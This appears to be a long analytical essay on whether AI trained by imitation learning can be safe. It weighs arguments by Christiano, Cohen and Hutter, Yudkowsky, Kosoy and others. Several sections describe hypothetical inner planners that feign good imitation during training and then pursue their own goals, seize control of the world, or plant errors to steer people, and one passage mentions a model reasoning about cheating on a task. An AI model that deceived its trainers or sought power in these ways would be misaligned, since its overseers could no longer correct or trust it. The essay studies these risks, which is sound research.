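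Training usually puts the human's distribution first. In that order, the divergence is infinite whatever else the robot does, because it never stacks the blocks in three seconds. If it did so by luck once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be 6.36 nats if it failed the rest of the time, and 6.40 if it divided the rest equally between failing and stacking slowly. Failing every other time would therefore still score slightly better than sometimes stacking slowly.

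The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concluded that imitation doesn't guarantee that a machine won't do anything its user wouldn't do, and that users shouldn't want such a guarantee. Some human failures do more harm than a collapsed pile of blocks. By the same measure, a machine that can't reproduce a surgeon's normal technique might do best by copying the surgeon's rare slips every time. This doesn't undermine Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction, but it shows that the closest available imitation can be much less safe than the person. The 2022 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the imitator can take any action the human can and that its candidate policies include the human's true policy.

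Responding in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen accepted that an imitator could fail like this if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction badly. Otherwise, he expected it to learn whatever human abilities it was able to learn. He thought that wanting the machine to solve the task in some non-human way amounted to wishing for safe general AI, which he agreed would be better than an imitation if people could establish that it was safe.

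This is a good answer for Cohen's own proposal, in which the actions are keystrokes that any computer can produce. But a model may be too small to work out which keys a person would press, or its training may get stuck on a poor solution. The problem is likely to get worse under Christiano's plan to imitate a person with AI assistants, because each round produces a more capable team for the next imitator to copy.

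### Meeting halfway

Christiano's suggested solution was for the human to work in a way that the machine can copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes this as a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva tries to tell which of them produced each result. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur is trained only to pass for Hugh.

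In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to take ten seconds to stack the blocks. Hugh always finishes his pile, and Eva can tell a finished pile from a collapsed one, so Arthur can't pass for Hugh by failing. Arthur can now imitate Hugh accurately by stacking slowly.

Arthur can learn a task this way only if Hugh and Arthur can both do it by the same method. In Christiano's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so they have no shared way of moving. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells the two apart, so Eva has to give detailed feedback or explain its judgements. For more advanced tasks, Hugh would probably need help from other AI systems.

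Eva could also make Arthur safer. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it can conclude that the action came from Arthur. Training would then discourage Arthur from taking such actions. Once Arthur is in use, most of its actions would go ahead immediately. Occasionally, at random or because another system flagged a possible mistake, the process would pause while Hugh chose an action and Eva tried to tell it apart from Arthur's.

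Cohen thought this seemed to combine the drawbacks of both approaches, or at least to be no better than imitation. He has a point about capability, because Hugh must give up any method Arthur can't copy. But it can be better than plain imitation, which would have taught the robot to knock the blocks over.

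## Does predicting people require a mind unlike a person's?

An imitator that reasons roughly as a person does will probably keep acting like that person in situations nobody recorded, but one that uses a quite different process may not. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 are unlikely to think like the people whose text they predict.

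### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Suppose someone picks two three-digit primes at random, 101 and 113, multiplies them and writes "11,413 = 101 × 113". A model predicting this text receives 11,413 first and must assign probabilities to what comes next. If it can use only the fact that a three-digit prime follows, its best option is to give all 143 such primes equal probability, for a loss of ln 143, or about 5.0 nats. If it can factor 11,413, it can give 101 and 113 a probability of one half each, which reduces the loss to about 0.7 nats. Training therefore rewards the model for factoring, even though the writer only had to multiply.

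Multiplying primes hundreds of digits long is quick, but computer scientists believe that factoring the product would take an ordinary computer impractically long. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes Yudkowsky's example precise. A fast program can produce whole documents of this kind with exactly the right probabilities. But a fast program that gave the right probability for each next digit could factor large numbers, because anyone could prompt it with "The prime factors of m are", using a number of their choice for m, and read off the answer.

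The writer knows the primes before the text reveals them, an advantage that a language model lacks when it writes such a text itself. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) explains that the model produces one piece at a time, and that everything it carries forward depends only on the prompt and the text so far. It can't choose two primes without writing them down, write their product and then remember the primes. If the text gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply.

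Wyeth makes the same point about people in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Suppose programmers had a perfect simulation of one of the shop's employees. Running it once would give them a realistic reply to a complaint. To find the probability of a refund, they could run it a thousand times and count. But to find the probability of the twenty-first word given the first twenty, they could use only the runs that happened to begin with those twenty words. If each word had one chance in two, that would be about one run in a million. Cleverer methods exist, but they also tend to need a lot of computation as the text gets longer. Training needs these probabilities because a single simulated reply will almost never match the real one, so comparing the two is a poor test of the simulation.

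### What follows and what Yudkowsky infers

The argument shows that a model could go on reducing its prediction errors long after it had passed the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky gives several other examples. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so a web page that lists the code before the text is easy to write and very hard to predict. News stories report events that nobody foresaw, and scientific papers report results that the researchers didn't know until they ran the experiment. One commenter had met skilled Google engineers who thought a model trained on the internet must stop at human intelligence until they heard the hash example.

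But knowing that a task has no ceiling doesn't let us predict how far any model will get. Another commenter imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of their opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that plays at random needs no skill and still wins a third of the time. Similarly, a language model can do badly on large primes and use its capacity on text where improvement is easier.

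Yudkowsky would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, because he thinks predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human. He compares the model to an actress who can predict your mistakes well enough to play you convincingly, without being as error-prone as you are.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the comparison in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine that the actress has to learn to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this won't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. People often predict one another's anger by letting themselves feel a little of it, which works because human brains are built alike. A language model starts out nothing like a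 person, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to find the same shortcut.

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that its title makes a bold claim about what GPTs are, while its argument supports only the much weaker claim that developers train them on a prediction task. This seems right. The primes example shows that a perfect predictor would need abilities that the people who wrote the text lacked, but it doesn't show what a real predictor does when it predicts an ordinary email.

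### The case against the inference

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, accepts that prediction has no ceiling at human intelligence, but argues that the difficulty of perfect prediction can't be what makes a language model think differently from a person. The commenter reasons that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will detect, and that doing this perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. One example is a friend of the commenter who helped analyse the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required a good prediction of what an enormous detector would record. Yudkowsky agreed that predicting text and predicting sensory input don't differ in this way in principle, and said he had meant only to rebut the idea of a ceiling.

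The commenter thinks limited resources matter more. Neither brains nor language models can predict everything, so both have to put their effort where it reduces errors most, and sometimes the easiest way to predict a person is to do what the person does. Suppose a child never carries when adding, and so writes 47 + 38 = 75. A model could memorize the child's answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, or it could just add without carrying. If the child also makes random slips, the model can learn how often they happen without predicting each one. An actress who anticipated every slip would need so much data and computation that the commenter compares her to someone who predicts lottery numbers.

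This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor has to think unlike a person, but it doesn't show that a predictor will think like one. The commenter expects both kinds of thinking. A model has different limits and a different design from a brain, so it might use human methods for some predictions and very strange ones for others.

Byrnes makes a different objection in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks Yudkowsky imagines prediction in models as too much like prediction in people. When a person predicts what somebody else will say, they predict sounds. To say the words, they also have to send commands to their own mouth and throat, and whether they do so depends on what they want. People tend to copy a skateboarder they admire and avoid copying one they despise. An actress predicts her character's next line and then chooses to say it. A base model has no separate step between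 predicting and writing. If it gives the letter "a" a 70% probability, it writes "a" 70% of the time.

Byrnes's objection removes one reason to expect an actress, because pretraining doesn't require a performer with her own wishes who decides to play a part. But it doesn't explain how the model arrived at 70%, and that calculation could still be very unlike human thought. Byrnes doesn't claim that models behave just like people. They may generalize differently in unfamiliar situations, and their training text includes fiction and raw data as well as ordinary human behaviour.

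He does credit imitation with about 99% of current models' skill. As an illustration, he guesses that a model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later training. Measured in bits, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%. But much of that improvement would come from learning to write coherent text at all, so the figure is weak evidence about how the model finds the idea behind the proof.

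### Solving problems by imitating, or imitating by solving problems

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people should think of GPT as a predictor, and that in the limit it would be much smarter than a human and think very differently from one. But he thought the training objective doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would write.

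Two models could both work out 17 × 24 correctly but in different ways. One might compute 408 inside its network because the answer comes next in the text. The other might write "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408", because a person working it out would write that. Only the second model gets its ability from copying a human method.

Christiano suggested a test in which a model predicts how a news story will turn out, then writes the thoughts of a person reasoning about the same story step by step. If the written reasoning reaches better conclusions than the direct prediction, the model has learned useful steps from people, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He expected each approach to do better in some ways, since models also pick up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack.

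In a 2022 discussion, Christiano said it strongly appeared that existing language models optimized because they imitated people who optimize. He said it was much easier to get a model to solve a hard problem by having it imitate a person solving one than by writing a text whose next words depended on the solution. He didn't think anyone could predict when this would change, but he considered each stronger model that still worked this way weak evidence that the change would come later.

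Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, argued in the same discussion that models would eventually switch to imitating by optimizing. She assumed that training works roughly like Solomonoff induction, which starts by giving more weight to simpler explanations. One explanation of human text is a direct model of a human brain, and networks come closer to being able to hold such a model as they grow. But the model's description is extremely long, so it starts with very little weight.

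A rival explanation is a sophisticated reasoner that uses knowledge of the rest of the world to work out what brains are like. It might infer, for example, that evolution favoured brains that save energy. Each extra bit of description halves an explanation's starting weight, so if the reasoner's description is ten bits shorter than the brain's, it starts with 1,024 times as much weight. If the two predict equally well, more data won't change that ratio. Kosoy thought a passive model of the whole world would take too much computation, and that in her theories, reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from pursuing goals. She therefore expected the winning explanation to be an agent, which some researchers fear would seek power.

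Another participant explained the idea less technically. People sometimes reason by deduction, by analogy or by calling up a visual memory. A model could learn all the history and culture that explain when a person uses each method. But it might be simpler for the model to search for the method that best fits the text so far, in which case it would be optimizing in order to imitate.

The answer depends largely on whether training favours programs that are short to describe or programs that run fast. One participant pointed out that gradient descent is very simple to describe but takes an enormous amount of computation. Many simple methods can produce good answers given a lot of computation, but few of them run fast. A search procedure therefore has a greater advantage if training favours only short descriptions than if it also favours speed.

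Kosoy replied that a planner would add little to the huge amount of computation needed to emulate a brain, so only an extreme penalty on slowness would exclude it, and such a penalty might make the model generalize worse. Participants in the discussion also noted that ordinary training doesn't directly reward speed. It mostly favours simple procedures among those that fit inside the network.

Having to fit inside the network is still a serious restriction on a computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must do any long search partly in writing, where it can copy the human reasoning in its pretraining data. It has no human example to copy for a short calculation inside the network, because people don't write down what their neurons do.

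Kosoy expected the switch to come before AI could do any task that needs reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of brains from their wider context. She couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, but found it very plausible that the models of 2022 hadn't reached that level. Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that the best models may now have reached it, but those models have had so much reinforcement learning that we can't use them to tell whether imitation alone would have caused the switch.

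### What researchers have found inside the models

Brain recordings give some support to the view that models process language as people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, the regions that specialize in language. The strongest ones account for close to 100% of the explainable variation in the network's responses to sentences. Both the models and the brain predict the next word before it arrives, register how unexpected it was when it does, and represent words in context. Researchers have also taken a method for locating the language network in people and applied it to 18 language models. Switching off the units it picked out harmed the models' language abilities far more than switching off random units.

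*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested whether this resemblance matters by developing models designed so that their activity would not match the brain's. These models became worse at language, and the paper concludes that language models need the match to stay competent. But brains and models may need the same information about a sentence and still use it differently.

The resemblance weakens in one respect as models improve. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, so researchers predict reading times from each word's surprisal, the negative log of the probability a model gives it. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as models have become better at predicting words, they have become worse at predicting reading times. Suppose a reader gives the next word a 5% chance, and a model that has memorized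 the passage from training gives it 90%. The word's surprisal is about 3.0 nats for the reader and 0.1 for the model, so the model fails to predict that the reader will slow down.

We would expect this from Yudkowsky's argument, since training has made the models better than human readers at the task they were trained on. But Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to more reading and better memory, and suggest giving models more human-like memories. A person with a perfect memory would also be a poor guide to how others read, but would not have an alien mind.

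At a finer level, the models' workings look very strange. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The model tracks how many characters it has used so far, represents that count as a position along a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with other quantities by rotating such curves. Nobody thinks about line breaks this way, but the essay points out that people aren't aware of their neurons' methods either. Cells that help the brain track location apparently use a high-dimensional doughnut shape. So a strange mechanism is only weak evidence that a model's reasoning is strange.

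In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gave evidence on both sides of this question. Researchers have found features inside models that correspond to human concepts, although researchers are more likely to notice and report features they recognize. He also showed a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which repeatedly used the phrase "they parted illusions". He was unsure what to make of this.

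Christiano's description seems to fit much of current models' written reasoning, especially before reinforcement learning changes it. The reasoning steps that Venhoff and colleagues found in base models are human methods. The description fits less well inside the network, where models can do some things that people can't and use representations nobody taught them. None of these studies found a general problem-solver behind the imitation, but most were of language processing or single small tasks, where one would be hard to see.

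### Giving the predictor more to go on

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepts that prediction is harder than simulation and that this could produce something like Yudkowsky's actress, but he doesn't think it has to. The gap disappears if the person is deterministic, always doing the same thing in exactly the same state and situation. One run of a perfect simulation would then show what the person will do next, without counting over many runs.

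Real people seem unpredictable largely because an observer doesn't know what is going on in their heads. Wyeth therefore suggests giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily measurements while it learns to predict their actions. In the primes example, this would be like letting the model see the writer's notes, so it only has to multiply. Simulating the person could then become the easiest way to predict them, and an imitator that simulates a person should still behave like them in new situations.

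The recordings could also make the task too easy. If an employee has already decided to offer a refund and is about to press the first key, the imitator could read the decision from the signals to the employee's fingers without learning how people decide. Wyeth proposes making the recordings gradually more out of date during training. The imitator might only have to detect a decision when the data is a tenth of a second old, but when it is ten seconds old, the imitator would have to work out how the employee gets from one state of mind to the next. He would also train the imitator from scratch instead of starting with a large language model, so that if the other precautions failed, it probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person.

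Wyeth considers the outside world the biggest obstacle. If a colleague interrupts the employee during those ten seconds, the imitator has to predict the colleague too, which again favors general reasoning about the world. The recordings would have to capture every outside influence on the person, which would require a very carefully controlled environment. Brain recordings would also have to be detailed enough to remove most of the uncertainty, and nobody knows how detailed that is. Even if all this worked, Wyeth expects the result to need much more computing power than a large language model with reinforcement learning to reach the same level of ability.

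## Could an AI trained only to imitate develop goals of its own?

An imitation of a person has to plan, because people plan. If a shop employee checks the stock before offering a replacement kettle, a good imitator of that employee must somehow work out what would happen to the customer if there were none left. Cohen has said that something would have gone very wrong if an imitator contained no planner, but that the planner should be "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive", like the people the imitator copies. The danger is that training might instead produce an inner planner that is much better at planning than the person, or one that pursues a goal the person doesn't have.

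In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could cause human extinction. One argument comes from a single tweet and others run to many pages, so they rewrote each as a list of steps. They rely on reasoning and report no experiments.

### Planning better than a person

Training tends to favour simple explanations of the data. Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should therefore end up with something close to the process behind them, which includes planning, but probably won't get that process exactly right. The result might be a planner whose aims differ from the person's.

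In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, or stops wanting more of something after a certain point, and the model learns to imitate them without that limit. A shop manager might want a decent profit this year, but "profit" is a simpler goal to describe, so the model might learn to plan for as much profit as possible, indefinitely. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. Small errors in an imitation may be harmless, and developers could try to use only types of model that can't plan this way.

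Cohen replied that a predictor would soon reject the hypothesis that people are superhuman planners. Such a planner would usually try to take over the world or do something similarly drastic, whatever its goal, and the humans in the data never do. A planner with human-like abilities and a slightly wrong goal might fit the data, but Cohen didn't see how a dangerously powerful one could.

Suppose the superhuman planner's description is 20 bits shorter than the human-like planner's, so it starts with about a million times as much weight. If the superhuman planner assigns each recorded choice half the probability that the human-like planner does, its advantage disappears after 20 choices. After 40, it has about a millionth of the human-like planner's weight.

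Krueger called this a very good argument but was imagining a neural network, which doesn't keep a list of hypotheses and update the probability of each. Such a network might learn through a series of sudden insights, along with some memorizing of whatever didn't fit them. It might discover planning first, and only later learn that people plan over short periods, with rules of thumb and many restrictions. Krueger feared a dangerous period after the model discovers planning but before it plans like a human, "warts and all".

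The danger during this period would depend on what the planner could do. In pretraining, the algorithm uses the model's predictions only to calculate a score, and nobody acts on them. A half-trained planner could do harm if developers deployed the model too early, or if the planner could somehow influence the rest of its own training. Longer training would help with the first problem, but developers would need a way to tell when the dangerous period had ended.

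Cohen and Hutter answer a slightly different version of the argument, in which acting optimally is a simpler idea than acting as a human would. They point out that a model has to fit all its data. Even if people acted optimally in a few situations, a model that predicted optimal behaviour there and human behaviour everywhere else would be more complicated than one that predicted human behaviour throughout. And people never act optimally in the relevant sense. Someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't seize control of the world to make sure that the paper is good. If a small change would turn the optimal planner into a better model of people, Cohen and Hutter expect training to make that change.

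This argument is convincing for a planner that would take over the world at the first opportunity, but less so for Krueger's original example, in which the planner may be no cleverer than a person and only its time horizon is wrong. An employee who answers complaints seldom faces a choice where a one-year plan and a hundred-year plan would lead to different actions. If the records contain no such choices, training on them can't correct the error. More varied records would help, because people reveal their limits when they go home at five or pass up easy money. A language model's training text is very varied, which should make this mistake less likely, though text often leaves out why someone stopped.

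Another commenter told Krueger that a system trained to distinguish the imitator from the human would easily notice if the imitator violently took over an AI laboratory. Krueger replied that indistinguishable imitation might be possible one day, but that we shouldn't expect it from developers working to a deadline. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about advanced imitators, so it doesn't remove this practical worry.

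### Choosing what to think about

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, would need goals, contrary to what their proponents often said. He said an oracle would need goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose which information to collect, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. A person who answers "7:30" when asked the time may not feel that they want anything, but they used a watch they bought to tell the time and turned their head, which they learned to do as a baby.

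Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that predicts very well might need a part that decides what to think about, and that this part would have the goal of predicting accurately. Almost any goal is easier to reach with control of all the world's resources, so the part might try to take over the world in order to predict better.

Predicting one action is a short-term goal, which already makes a takeover less useful. But Cohen and Hutter's main answer concerns what the part would believe about its own effects. To choose between actions, it needs some model of what each would do. Here are two models that fit everything it has experienced:

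| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| What the part's choices affect | The rest of the current calculation | The calculation, a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world |
| What happens after the prediction | Irrelevant | Part of the model |
| Fit with past experience | Good | Equally good |
| Complexity | Lower | Higher |

If part of the AI developed its own goals, it would never have seen its choices affect the outside world before a calculation ended, because engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't disturb anything outside it. A narrow model that covers only the calculation would therefore include everything that part needs to predict accurately. If it prefers simple explanations, it will use this narrow model, which doesn't include an outside world to take over.

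Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model needs extra instructions even if a predictor of people must already know a lot about Earth, including the computer it runs on. A planner has to compare actions it might take, but a description of Earth, however complete, contains only the action it actually takes. Similarly, a film of a chess game shows every move that was made, but a viewer who wants to know whether another move would have been better has to choose a piece to move and work out what would follow. The planner would have to pick out a particular computer in its model of Earth, change that computer's state to match each action, and calculate what would happen next. The instructions for doing this make the wide model more complicated.

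Yudkowsky had pointed out in the same essay that no computation is completely isolated. A spinning hard drive, for example, slightly moves nearby objects through gravity. Cohen and Hutter accept that a calculation might affect the world through a hardware flaw, but they argue that until this first happened, the part would have no experience of such effects and no reason to look for them.

This is one of their two most important rebuttals, and it works best for ordinary pretraining. The text already exists, so nothing the model does can make it easier to predict. Whatever the model predicts, the next piece of text is still what the human wrote, so its predictions don't change what follows. Krueger described a common intuition that such training is safe because the model only optimizes its performance on the current example. He thought this intuition had some merit but could give people false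 confidence.

A model can learn from text about effects it has never experienced, which is one reason for caution. Computer scientists have published many descriptions of hardware flaws, and physicists knew that an atomic bomb would probably work before anyone had exploded one. Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model is more complicated but don't estimate by how much. A planner that thought the wide model improbable might still test it if it had nothing to lose by doing so.

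The rebuttal is also weaker if an imitator keeps learning while in use. A system like Cohen's household imitator would see how people responded to its actions. If training rewarded accuracy over a long series of predictions, a planner might score better by making people more predictable. Developers can reduce this incentive by scoring each prediction separately, as pretraining normally does, but they would have to keep doing so after deployment.

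### Simulating someone else's plans

Yudkowsky made a shorter argument in the 2023 tweet, which Cohen and Hutter cite. If a system can simulate a person who does mathematics or works out how to reach a goal, then somewhere inside it is "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Means-end reasoning is choosing actions because they lead to a goal. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the part that does this reasoning then discovers that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its goals.

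One reply is that people are fairly good at means-end reasoning but a bit lazy about it. An AI that predicts people has to simulate that kind of reasoning, but it isn't clear why it would need the kind that uses every available resource.

They also think the argument confuses making a plan with carrying it out. A planning routine needs information about the goal, the available actions and their effects. Suppose an imitator simulates a businesswoman who wants to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money from a bank account. Its planning routine produces a list of emails and payments. No computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments, and the argument gives no reason why the routine would do that.

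The only direct effect of the imitator's planning routine is that its answer changes the contents of the computer's memory. The routine could exploit this only if its task were to find the best values to write there. But the imitator uses the routine to simulate people, and people don't plan by writing values into that computer's memory.

Cohen and Hutter are right that the ability to plan doesn't give a system a goal of its own. However, developers increasingly connect models to email, bank accounts and other tools, and a model that imitates someone who plans and then acts will probably do both. If the imitation is accurate, the model will carry out the sort of plan that person would have made, so its safety depends on whom it imitates and how well. Later training could also redirect its planning ability towards another goal.

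### Behaving well until training ends

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors discussed deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Cohen and Hutter restate that argument in terms of imitation learning by comparing two models that training might produce. One works out what a person might do and gives each action the right probability, while the other has an inner planner that controls the output to pursue a goal of its own.

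The planner believes that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that training will change its parameters if it imitates badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. So it imitates people well during training to preserve its goal, and pursues that goal afterwards. Both models would earn the same score during training. Hubinger and his co-authors argued that gradient descent might produce a deceptive planner, but did not claim that this was the more likely outcome.

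Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence about imitators. Hubinger has said that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* applies it directly to a system trained to predict. Some goals that are very simple to describe may give such a system a reason to predict well during training. Once the system expects that nobody will alter it again, it might stop predicting well, even if it still could. The essay attributes this to a neural network's tendency to learn certain kinds of simple solution, which an imitator could have too.

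Cohen and Hutter doubt that the planner would acquire the necessary beliefs. An inner planner would exist only because it had helped make accurate predictions, and each prediction is complete before the algorithm adjusts the parameters. The planner therefore does not need to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment.

The planner also need not think of the adjusted network as itself. People normally care about the person they will be tomorrow, but existing planning programs choose actions without identifying themselves with any part of the world. Deceptive alignment requires a planner that believes it will persist and cares about what it will be able to do later. Cohen and Hutter think such a planner is more complicated, and so less likely to emerge, than Hubinger's argument suggests.

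Language models have more of the relevant information than this rebuttal implies. Pretraining text explains how developers train and use models, and a model needs to understand those explanations to predict research papers well. An inner planner might not apply this information to its own situation, but it wouldn't have to discover from its own experience that training exists.

### Would training remove the planner?

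The other important rebuttal is that a deceptive planner couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to work out what a person would do. While the planner pretends to be a faithful imitator, it only approves that part's answer. Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do this just as well. The planner's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as recognizing unusual cases, so training should gradually replace the planner with a fixed "yes".

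The planner couldn't easily choose outputs that keep training from changing it. If it disapproves of the imitation, the prediction gets worse and training changes the planner. If it approves, training will usually still adjust its parameters, because a network has a huge number of them and the planner has only one useful choice.

A simplified calculation shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Let $q$ be the probability that the imitating part gives to the reply an employee really sent, and let $g$ be how strongly the planner approves, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the network gives the real reply a probability of $gq$ and that the planner controls $g$ through an internal number $z$, using a common formula:

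$$L = -\ln(gq), \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = -(1-g)$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error that training tries to reduce. When the planner approves with strength 0.9, the slope has a size of 0.1, and training pushes the planner towards approving more. At a strength of 0.9999, the size is only 0.0001. Training therefore quickly makes the planner cooperate, then nearly stops changing it. In this simple network, a planner that always cooperated could last for a long time.

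In real training, developers often also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step unless the data pushes it back up. If the shrinkage is 0.003% per step, an unused parameter falls to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. A fixed "yes" needs very few parameters, while a planner with a goal and beliefs about its training presumably needs many. Training could also repurpose the planner's parameters for the rest of the network, as Cohen and Hutter expect. Their conclusion is therefore plausible, but how quickly this would happen depends on the details of the network and its training.

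The answer also depends on whether the planner is separate from the part that imitates. If they share parameters, training can't simply replace one and leave the other unchanged. Cohen and Hutter imagine a network that identifies the subject of an image or the artist in an audio recording. If developers stopped training it on audio, its parameters would specialize in images, and it would gradually lose the ability to identify artists. They expect that an ability to decide whether to imitate would fade in the same way if it went unused.

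The audio comparison works less well if the planner does most of the predicting. Kosoy expected the best explanation of human behaviour to be a sophisticated reasoner that pursues goals. Such a planner would use nearly all its abilities in every prediction, so training would preserve them. It would leave unused only its willingness to stop imitating under certain conditions, which might involve very few parameters. Training might still make prediction a fixed habit instead of a means to some other goal, but the audio example doesn't show that it would.

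Cohen and Hutter say this is "not a knockdown argument". They put much more trust in arguments that don't depend on a model's architecture, because nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like. They say recurrence, in which a network feeds its results back into itself, complicates the argument, as does using the same parameters in several parts of the network. Transformers already use the same parameters for every piece of text they read, so this caveat applies to existing systems too.

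### Simulated beings and fictional villains

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited computation, such as Solomonoff induction. Some of the simplest programs it runs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. The beings might guess that someone is using programs like the one simulating them to make predictions. They could then produce data that matches human behaviour, wait until the predictor relied on their data, and plant an error that would lead people to build an AI serving the beings' interests. Christiano thinks this may or may not be a problem for the advanced AI that people will actually build.

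Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world's data to imitate. A program that made the same choice directly, without simulating any beings, should be simpler. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Cohen guessed that the program with beings would take about 96 bits to describe and the direct one about 30, which would make the program with beings roughly $2^{66}$ times less probable.

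Christiano answered that the program could instead search many worlds for signals that beings had deliberately made easy to find. He thought this search would very probably be simpler than the direct one. Cohen accepted that it would save a lot of bits, and tentatively guessed that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The bit counts are too uncertain for the calculation to settle the dispute.

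Others have questioned different parts of the argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that nobody can compute the ideal predictor's starting probabilities, so the beings couldn't calculate exactly how it would respond to them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its writer moving somewhat away from the view that if an ideal reasoner took the beings seriously, people should too, and the reasoner's predictions wouldn't be under attack. This debate gives little reason to expect simulated beings in a practical imitator, which wouldn't have the computing power to simulate a universe in order to predict a letter.

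Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* suggests a more practical danger. In Cohen and Hutter's summary, a model starts to treat its recent outputs as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that such a story ends with the AI taking over the world, so it continues the story that way. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

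Cohen and Hutter argue that a model trained on human text should normally infer that a human wrote the text, because a human did. Someone could deliberately prompt it with a story about a hostile AI, but it would still imitate a human author. A human author can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out, so an imitation of that author wouldn't carry one out even if its output were connected to the internet.

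This argument works for takeovers, but a human author can write a convincing blackmail letter or fraudulent invoice, and a model that sent one as part of a story would do real harm. A model that knew more than any author might also make the story's plans more realistic, although it would no longer be imitating the author accurately. The assumption that humans wrote the text is also becoming less true, because AI systems now write a lot of what appears online. A model trained on recent text will sometimes correctly conclude that the writer is an AI.

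### What remains uncertain about large networks

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth favours imitation but is more cautious about its safety. He suspects that imitation learning with massive neural networks isn't safe by default, and thinks developers would have to solve various problems with inner planners. He claims only that some safe method of imitation should exist.

He is unsure whether an inner planner that arose because people are hard to predict would develop long-term goals beyond prediction. Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals mainly address planners that seize control, so they apply less to an imitator that merely stops behaving like the person it imitates in unfamiliar situations.

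Wyeth regards that failure as a fairly ordinary machine learning problem. A commenter was sceptical, because many researchers have already tried to get models to work in unfamiliar situations and it has been notoriously difficult. Wyeth answered that neural networks are rapidly improving at this and that researchers are beginning to understand why. He also mentioned a more pessimistic follow-up by Cohen. This is probably *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which is about reinforcement learning systems that developers keep close to a predictor.

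Cohen and Hutter's burden of proof is reasonable for judging whether an argument establishes its conclusion. But a developer deciding whether to run millions of powerful imitators might want more than the lack of a convincing argument that they are dangerous.

Base models are the most relevant systems to test, because finished assistants have usually had reinforcement learning too. One person who experimented with base models reported that the models often started writing about world domination if a prompt even hinted at human-level AI. Human writers often do the same, so this could be accurate imitation rather than evidence that the models had goals of their own.

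A goal that belongs to a character the model is imitating should disappear when the prompt changes. If a base model had a goal of its own, the goal should show up across unrelated texts, such as complaints, recipes and football reports, and should sometimes make the model's predictions worse in ways that advance the goal. Researchers could look for prediction errors that consistently favour the same outcome.

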